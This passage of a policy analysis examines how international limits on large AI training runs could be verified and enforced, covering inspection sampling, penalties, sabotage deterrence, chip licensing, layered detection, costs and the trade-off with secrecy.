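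Treating refusal as a violation removes the advantage of stonewalling, but it doesn't get inspectors in. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal was a clear warning, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

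A careful cheat might commit several small violations, each with a plausible excuse. Suppose each of five incidents has an independent 40% chance of being innocent. The chance that all five are innocent is about 1%, but a verifier who considered each incident separately and accepted its excuse would never act. Baker and colleagues suggest imposing a partial penalty for ambiguous violations, or the full penalty with some probability.

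### Whether the finding comes in time

In the sampling example, inspectors read the chips' logs at the end of a 30-day round, when a month-long run has already finished. If they spread the same 1,255 inspections evenly over the month, they would have an even chance of finding a snapshot from the run by about day 17. They would reach that chance by about day 9 if every chip in the run already held a snapshot, but each chip takes one only every ten days on average, so many chips inspected early would have none yet. Clarification and access to the site could take another six days, plus however long the council needs to decide, which leaves a week at most to stop the run. Doubling the number of inspections would give an even chance by about day 11 instead of day 17, because the chips would still need time to take snapshots.

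Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can usually detect violations several times faster by paying several times as much. They doubt that saving a few hours is worthwhile when governments take days to deliberate. A precautionary pause helps more, because it stops the run while they deliberate. But it would not stop a run on hidden chips, and the million chips missing from public estimates could together reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three days.

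Once training ends, destroying the data centre doesn't destroy the model. A late finding can still justify penalties, and it gives other countries time to prepare. They could also try to deny the violator enough chips to run the model widely. But Scher and colleagues warn that if a model is dangerous to use, inspectors would have to monitor both training and model use on every large cluster, which is more intrusive than monitoring training alone.

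Over a long agreement, the time available to respond also shrinks. Gan's model starts with a leading country that has paused and a rival six months behind. If the rival secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. Installed computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the rival would need only 5.74 months. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 19 of Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from voluntary cooperation. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 32, and doubling it would make cooperation unworkable from the start.

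These figures come from an illustrative scenario in which computing power doubles every six months, and the national payoffs are assumptions. Even so, the direction of the effect seems right, and a treaty that lets chip stocks grow would have to keep getting faster at detecting and responding to violations. For this reason, Scher and colleagues' draft would let the council cap yearly chip production. They consider going further and destroying existing chips and factories, so that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but reject this because it would also end safe uses of AI.

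### Penalties for companies and for states

A regulator can fine a company or prosecute its managers. If a company expects to gain $1 billion from a violation and has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $10 billion to deter it. Prison sentences avoid the need for such large fines because managers have to serve them personally. Scher and colleagues would require every country to pass laws that punish banned research severely enough to deter it. As a precedent, they cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which punished the disclosure of nuclear secrets with fines and imprisonment. But severe penalties also encourage companies to hide honest mistakes, so the law should probably be more lenient with companies that report themselves. A government is also unlikely to prosecute anyone for a training run it ordered.

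If a state broke the rules, the United States and its allies could cut off its supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. The state would keep the chips it already had, so the cutoff would hurt it only gradually. China also has less to lose than most countries, because American export controls already deny it the best chips. Scher and colleagues would strengthen the threat by letting members of the agreement trade chips freely under monitoring, while normally refusing sales to outsiders. If the United States were the violator, China could do little in response, because the most important suppliers are American or in countries friendly to the United States.

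The injured side could instead suspend the agreement and resume its own training. It needs nobody's permission to do this, and in Gan's model the threat of it deters both sides from cheating. But suspension also restarts the race the agreement was supposed to prevent. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, a country that punishes a violation this way endangers itself. A limited suspension, such as allowing the injured side one training run as large as the violator's, would be more proportionate but would still add to the danger.

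Economic sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans are less dangerous but slow. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits that led to most of them being lifted. That took nine years, which is far too long to stop a training run. The United States and China can also each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves.

### Deterrence by sabotage

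*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival seemed close to a decisive lead, instead of waiting for penalties to work. The expectation of sabotage would discourage everyone from seeking such a lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike that doctrine, which threatens retaliation for an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds.

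The threatened actions range from spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, to open attacks on data centres and threats against other targets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to make clear in advance which actions would lead to which responses, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities.

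Scher and colleagues include a version of this in their draft treaty. As a last resort, a state could use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a facility to prevent the development of superintelligence. It would have to announce publicly what it was attacking and under what conditions it would stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a promise not to retaliate would be much less reliable if the target were a data centre in the United States or China, which do have them.

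The attacker also has to know what it is attacking. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how American analysts could see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. They could also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms, just as DeepSeek-R1 surprised many American officials in January 2025. If each side fears that the other is about to strike, it has a reason to strike first. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that deterrence through such attacks assumes there is a stage of progress that outsiders can both detect and interrupt in time.

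*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in a rival state's saboteurs. It also questions whether leaders would carry out the threat, since past sabotage has typically happened in wartime. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep making AI easier to develop. It calls escalation a serious danger but notes that an unrestrained race also increases that danger.

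Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make the threats predictable. This is a good argument for agreeing on red lines and keeping an emergency channel open, but a weaker one for relying on sabotage to enforce a treaty. Inspections would reduce the risk of attacking an innocent site, but they would also give each side a precise list of the other's data centres, so governments might refuse inspections.

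### Chips that stop without a new licence

A less violent way to stop a run is to build a limit into the chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe a scheme called offline licensing, in which a digital key unlocks a chip for a set number of operations. When the chip has used them up, it shuts down or slows until the owner installs a new key. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, so this also works in isolated data centres. After a suspicious finding, the verifier can withhold the next key.

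How quickly withholding licences works depends on how much computing each licence allows. Suppose every chip gets enough for 30 days at 40% of top speed. A state with 2.7 million H100-equivalents would then have up to 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP left when the verifier stopped issuing licences, enough for 28 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Keeping the remainder below a single run would mean limiting each licence to about a day. The owner would then depend on the verifier every day, and a short dispute or computer failure could shut down a country's AI services.

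*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that some chips could get offline licensing through a firmware update within a year. The paper says firmware alone wouldn't be fully secure but could make workarounds unreliable or very expensive. A state could try to forge licences, reset the counter or refuse the update. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes hardware protection as more robust but slower to introduce. Licences can't stop old chips that never had the feature, and a state would probably use those for a secret run.

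The keys are the hardest part to agree on, because whoever can refuse a licence can switch off the chips.

| Who issues licences | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker | Simplest to set up | Its government could switch off other countries' chips |
| Each state, for its own chips | No foreign control | A violator would license itself |
| Both rivals, who must both sign | Neither can license itself | Either can shut down the other's AI industry |
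| Any three of five agreed parties | No single state can grant or block a licence | Three parties could collude, or a hacker could steal their keys |

Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any such enforcement action, which favours the last arrangement. The United States and China could each hold one key and agree on three other holders, but they would have to find three that neither could pressure.

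*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also describes disabling chips that move to a prohibited country, belong to a banned owner or fall under new export controls. These examples show how easily the power to disable chips could expand beyond its original use. A government that accepted the chips to enforce a limit on training might later lose the use of them in a trade dispute, and a government could disable chips at domestic companies or universities it disliked. The treaty could restrict the grounds for refusing a licence, but the owner of a disabled chip would have to wait for a ruling before using it again.

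Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found off-switches in four and firmware licensing in three. Their last resort is to cut the power to a whole monitored site, which requires no new chip. But the site's operator answers to the state under suspicion, so inspectors would need their own access to the power switch to stop a run without that state's consent.

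## How coverage trades off against cost

The equipment and inspectors for a monitoring regime would probably cost little compared with the chips. The larger burdens are slower computing, exposed secrets, years of development, and the power the regime gives to whoever runs it. These all grow as the limit on training is lowered. But spending more doesn't always improve detection, because a state will cheat wherever the regime is weakest.

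### What each part costs

| Cost | Published or calculated figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for existing racks | 0.1–0.5% of the racks' value, for blocking hidden links | Desk estimate by MIRI, no prototype |
| Replacing insecure chips | $120 billion for 4 million H100s | Illustrative sum by Baker and colleagues |
| Slower training, for repeatable arithmetic | 1.6–8.2% | Measured, on eight chips |
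| Slower training, for weight snapshots | About 4.5% | Worked example, assuming one-second pauses |
| Stored records, training | 8 petabytes for 10,000 checkpoints of a large model | Calculated from the model's size |
| Stored records, customer use | 10 terabytes a day for 576 chips | Desk estimate |
| Inspectors | 15,000 inspections a year to catch runs of 10²⁶ FLOP | Calculated, with no trial inspections behind it |
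| Delay | Weeks or months for network taps, years for secure chips | Design goal and expert estimates |
| Exposed secrets, concentrated power | No figure | |

Only one of these figures comes from a measurement on AI chips. The rest could be wrong by a large factor, but they are good enough to show which costs matter most.

At $2 per chip-hour, the month-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier examples costs about $56 million in computing if its chips run at full speed. Repeatable arithmetic would add $0.9–4.6 million, snapshots about $2.5 million, and re-running 230 of the run's 10,000 segments about $1.3 million. Together these would add 8–15% to that cost, well above the 1% that Shavit thought owners would accept easily.

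Inspectors cost much less than even a small loss of computing. Even if each inspected only 50 chips a year, 15,000 inspections would take 300 people. At an assumed $300,000 each, including travel, they would cost $90 million a year. Losing 1% of the computing on 20 million H100s would cost about $3.5 billion a year.

A verifier should therefore usually hire more inspectors if that lets the chips run faster. Taking snapshots one-fifth as often, for example, would require 17,000 extra inspections, which would cost about $100 million a year. If a tenth of the world's chips were in runs of that size, the owners would save about $1.3 billion.

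Storage is a minor expense. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, the disks to hold a year of customer records for 576 chips would cost about $73,000, or 0.2% of the value of the racks.

Secure chips would take the longest. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip security good enough against a state that fears being caught. Producing and installing new chips might take another four years. They think adding the features to existing chips could take only one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Overall, the process would take three to nine years. Chip tracking could start long before that and would shorten the wait.

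### How the bill grows as the limit falls

The table extends the earlier sampling calculation to smaller runs. It again assumes 20 million H100-equivalents, a month-long run at full speed, and a 90% chance of detection.

| Smallest run to catch | Inspections a year | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each | Inspectors, at 50 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 15,000 | 15 | 300 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 153,000 | 153 | 3,060 |
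| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 million | 1,530 | 30,600 |

Catching runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as many inspections as catching runs of 10²⁶. At the slower pace, the inspectors alone would cost about $9 billion a year. For runs of 10²² FLOP, which need only about four H100s for a month, inspectors would have to examine nearly half of the world's AI chips every month.

At some point it becomes cheaper to station inspectors at data centres permanently than to examine randomly chosen chips. Scher and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Placing two inspectors at each of the world's estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts would require 670 to 2,650 people. Covering every data centre above 0.1 megawatts would require 20,000 to 60,000.

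Many of the smaller sites have no AI chips, so the true number would be lower. Governments could also make owners move small clusters into shared buildings and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. That would require fewer inspectors, but the owners would have to pay for the move and trust whoever runs the building.

A lower threshold also covers people who have little to do with the danger. Baker and colleagues study only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, and suggest that governments might set the threshold as high as hundreds of thousands of chips. A threshold that high would exempt most universities, but it would also leave a state free to train any model that stayed below it, and better algorithms make such models more capable every year.

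### Six layers and what they add up to

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the prover described its declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that known data centres aren't doing anything else, and that there are no hidden data centres. They identify six "layers", each a set of similar methods that could in principle do all four tasks. Their paper draws on 18 interviews with experts but had not yet been through formal peer review.

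| Layer | What could defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A stolen key, or a back door left by the chipmaker | Needs major work, and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Work that never crosses a tapped cable | Some parts exist |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-runs of declared work | Work small enough to hide in the margin of error | Several unsolved problems |
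| Whistleblower programmes | A small team that is loyal or afraid | Close to ready |
| Interviews with staff | The same team, well rehearsed | Close to ready |
| National intelligence | Good counter-intelligence | In use today |

The appeal of several layers is that a cheat has to get past all of them. Nobody has measured how often any of the six would catch a violation, so suppose that each of three layers has a 50% chance and that they fail independently. The chance that at least one of them catches the cheat is

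1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5%

This is a large gain from three mediocre methods, but it falls just short of the 91% needed to deter the state in the earlier example, which valued a prohibited model at ten times the penalty. All six layers at 50% each would give 98.4%.

Layers add much less coverage when they share a weakness. For example, each layer alone might catch half of all violations, but the state may have found a way to defeat every layer at once.

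| Chance that the state can defeat every layer at once | Three layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 76% | 80% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |

If there is a 20% chance that one failure defeats every layer of verification, the chance of detection can't exceed 80%, however many layers the verifier pays for. Adding a different kind of evidence then helps more than adding another layer of the same kind.

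A single failure could defeat several verification methods at once. A project run by 40 loyal people in a disguised building could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and much of national intelligence. Network taps and power meters both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so a state that compromised those computers could defeat both. Taps and meters also don't help in a building the verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues add chip tracking and locked servers to fill that gap, but neither would stop a state from using old chips that nobody had tracked or locked.

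The layers can also strengthen each other. A state that tampers with thousands of chips needs engineers to find the flaw and technicians to exploit it, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who built and ran the data centres. But the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI systems to be able to do all AI research by 2028. If they are right, a secret project may need far fewer people, and three of the six layers would lose much of their value.

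Detection also depends on which check the state chooses to evade. If a regime catches 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, a careful state will hide a data centre, and the regime will have a 30% chance of catching it. Raising the 95% to 99% would cost money without improving that chance. It could still help against a state that combines small violations, such as hiding a few chips and doing a little unexplained work at a declared site.

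More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of six layers produced a false alarm about an honest state once in 20 years on average, and the errors were independent, the state would face at least one false alarm in about one year in four.

### Assurance against secrecy

In 1963, Moscow would accept three nuclear test inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. The dispute shows how hard it is to judge the value of secrecy. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than technical calculations, because every inspection that reassured the Americans also gave them a chance to spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so a compromise on five inspections might not have saved the wider ban.

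A simple example suggests that knowing where to look matters more than the number of visits. Suppose satellite images and electricity records leave 100 suspicious buildings in a country, one of which holds a prohibited training run. Three visits to buildings chosen at random would have a 3% chance of finding it, seven would have a 7% chance, and the 20 visits a year allowed in Scher and colleagues' draft would have a 20% chance. Good intelligence would improve these odds far more than a few extra visits, and it would expose fewer innocent sites.

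Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work War on the Rocks discusses, argue that arms control is rare because access that lets a state check a rival's compliance can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors have to enter a factory that holds trade secrets to find out which. This is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system.

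AI data centres are large and hard to move, like missile silos, but the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can bring more computing into use, where its bottlenecks are, and which buildings are used for military work.

Reports on computing use could leak sensitive information even if no inspector saw any code. If every data centre reported each day how much computing it had used for training, a rival could work out when a laboratory starts its big runs, how often they fail, and roughly when its next model is due. Monthly reports would reveal less, but a month-long violation could be over before the first report arrived. Reports that combine several laboratories would protect each of them but would make a single cheat harder to identify.

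Better analysis software helps a verifier spot suspicious patterns, but it also helps the verifier extract secrets from harmless records. An owner who realises this will want to release fewer records, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. War on the Rocks treats this cycle as the central difficulty of verifying AI agreements.

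It also complicates keeping chips and records for inspectors to re-examine later with better tools. A rival could use the same tools to learn information that nobody could extract when the owner handed the records over. The cable-monitoring design described earlier limits this risk fairly well, because the owner keeps the original data and the verifier holds only fingerprints. Keeping whole chips or images of them is riskier.

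War on the Rocks proposes monitoring equipment that separates the compliance result from all other information and lets the owner check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. It is still conjecture that this would work against a hostile government.

The list of data centres is sensitive because an attacker could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent is helpful, but both countries had submarines and bombers that could survive an attack on the declared bases, while a country with most of its computing in a few giant data centres has no such reserve.

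### Three regimes compared

A government could choose among many combinations of these methods. Three examples cover most of the range.

The lightest regime would require states to declare their largest training runs and data centres, and would rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers to catch false declarations. A middle regime would also track chips from the factory and put taps, meters and memory checks on large clusters. The strictest regime is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, which aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence and sorts training runs by size.

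| Training compute | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, when further training an existing model | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without a report |

Developers who wanted approval would have to show inspectors all their training code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Owners would have to get permission to move chips, and ask for it two weeks in advance. If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to turn it off.

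The 16-chip limit is consistent with the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed would reach 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

| | Declarations and intelligence | Tracked chips and retrofitted monitors | The draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | What states declare and others discover | New chips, declared old chips, and traffic at large clusters | All clusters above 16 H100s, chip factories and much AI research |
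| Money | Mainly salaries | Probably billions of dollars a year, mostly in lost computing | No published total, but frontier training would stop |
| Secrets exposed | Few | Usage patterns, and code if a check fails | Code and data for every approved run |
| Readiness | Months | Parts exist, but nobody has tested a complete system | 120 days on paper, years for secure chips |
| Detection floor against a determined state | No dependable floor | About 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, if the state has only a few thousand hidden chips | Intended to be 10²⁴ FLOP, but perhaps 10²⁵ in practice |

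The last row gives rough estimates based on calculations in earlier sections. They assume that chips run at 40% of top speed, whereas the inspection figures above assume full speed. Under the lightest regime, a state could misdescribe the work of a known data centre. One with as many chips as Colossus 2 could do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under a month, and only an insider or a spy might reveal it. The middle regime would make this much harder, so its floor depends mainly on hidden chips. At 40% of top speed, a concealed site with 5,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months and 6 × 10²⁵ in a year.

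The draft agreement wouldn't necessarily find that site either. Its extra inspectors would spend most of their time on known clusters, where the middle regime is already fairly strong. The large increase in control might therefore lower the detection floor only slightly against a determined state. It would do more against companies and individuals, who can't call on a government to hide them.

The ban on research is probably the draft's most valuable addition. If algorithms kept improving threefold every year, a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips could do two years from now what takes 45,000 chips today. Slowing that research would limit how much more a hidden cluster could do over time. But the restrictions would apply to an estimated thousands or tens of thousands of researchers.

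Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. The US government might also have to compensate owners for any chips it seized.

The concentration of power is harder to accept. The United States and China could each veto any decision of the governing council. The head of the technical body could tighten the training limits for up to 30 days without waiting for the council. Most countries would have no vote on the rules governing their own data centres, and a country would have to hand over or disable its larger clusters before leaving.

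Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. This is a serious argument if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the draft would create a powerful surveillance system long before it was needed. A middle regime limits this danger by leaving small-scale computing and research alone. Baker and colleagues would also require several parties to approve any use of equipment that can switch chips off.

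### A weak regime soon or a strong one later

The best argument for starting with a modest regime is that waiting makes enforcement harder. Each chip sold without a record is another that inspectors must find later. Scher and colleagues think large secret state data centres probably don't exist yet, but governments may build them as they come to see AI as decisive. Declarations and interviews need little new technology, and they would give both sides practice in handling false alarms while the stakes are still low.

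One objection to accepting a weak agreement is that it can last. The 1963 test ban treaty exempted underground nuclear tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on conducting them for more than 25 years. They did not sign a treaty limiting those tests to 150 kilotons until 1974. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres might also persuade politicians that they had solved the problem. Still, the alternative in 1963 was probably no treaty at all, and an AI agreement could reduce the risk by setting a date for reviewing its limits and inspection powers.

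The stronger objection is that a regime with gaps gives an advantage to states that cheat. If two rivals promise not to train above 10²⁵ FLOP and only one keeps the promise, the other gets a lead it couldn't have won in an open race. Both sides know this. Scher and colleagues expect that if governments declared their chips voluntarily, Beijing and Washington would each assume the other was hiding some. A slow start could also give a cheating state time to hide chips before inspections became strict.

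How much an undetected violation matters depends on what the rule requires honest states to give up. If they only have to report large runs, they can keep training, so a state that cheats successfully gains surprise, but its rivals haven't fallen behind by complying. Under a ban, honest states have stopped training, and an undetected run could give the cheater a decisive lead. A regime that misses half of all violations may therefore be good enough for a reporting rule but dangerous for a ban.

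This favours introducing the rules in the same order as the means of checking them. Scher and colleagues sketch a plan in which the United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and limited data on chips, then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would test ways of checking chip use before agreeing to a ban. The plan's main weakness is that it may be too slow. If dangerous models arrive within two or three years, the two countries might still be exchanging reports when they need inspectors.

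Governments that had to act quickly would have worse options. The Institute for Progress warns that without better technology, a reliable agreement would need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns, so "pacing" AI development could in practice mean pausing it. Better equipment would let governments restrict a few dangerous activities and allow the rest to continue.

### Who pays for the research

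Very little money has gone into that equipment. Baker and colleagues report that in 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropy, gave $4.1 million for research on FlexHEG, the design that puts a guardian processor beside each AI chip. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy announced a programme expected to provide another $2 million to $10 million for controls built into hardware, only some of it for verification. The Institute for Progress cites an optimistic count of barely 50 people worldwide working on technical verification of AI.

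Hardware is a large part of the problem. The Institute for Progress says that one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. The entire 2024 FlexHEG grant would have bought one rack. A good cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is more than most university laboratories can afford but far less than the cost of a frontier training run.

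In one of the few pilots so far, the UK's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, using the protected areas that some processors already offer. The pilot showed that the parties could test a model without handing it over. But they were cooperating, so it shows little about what would happen if one of them owned the hardware and wanted to cheat.

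In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for pacing AI development. The Institute for Progress then proposed a much larger programme, which has not been funded. A consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would set up shared test clusters and lend them to companies, agencies and non-profit groups. It would then coordinate building a complete data centre whose work outsiders could verify, and ask intelligence agencies to try to defeat the monitoring. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would pay for working prototypes, as its predecessor did with Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty.

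The most useful test may be a contest in cheating. Each team would get a small cluster drawing less than a megawatt and sign mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. The contest could give the first real estimates of how often monitors miss a violation and how often they accuse an honest owner. It would reveal less about hidden data centres, because every team would know where the other clusters were.
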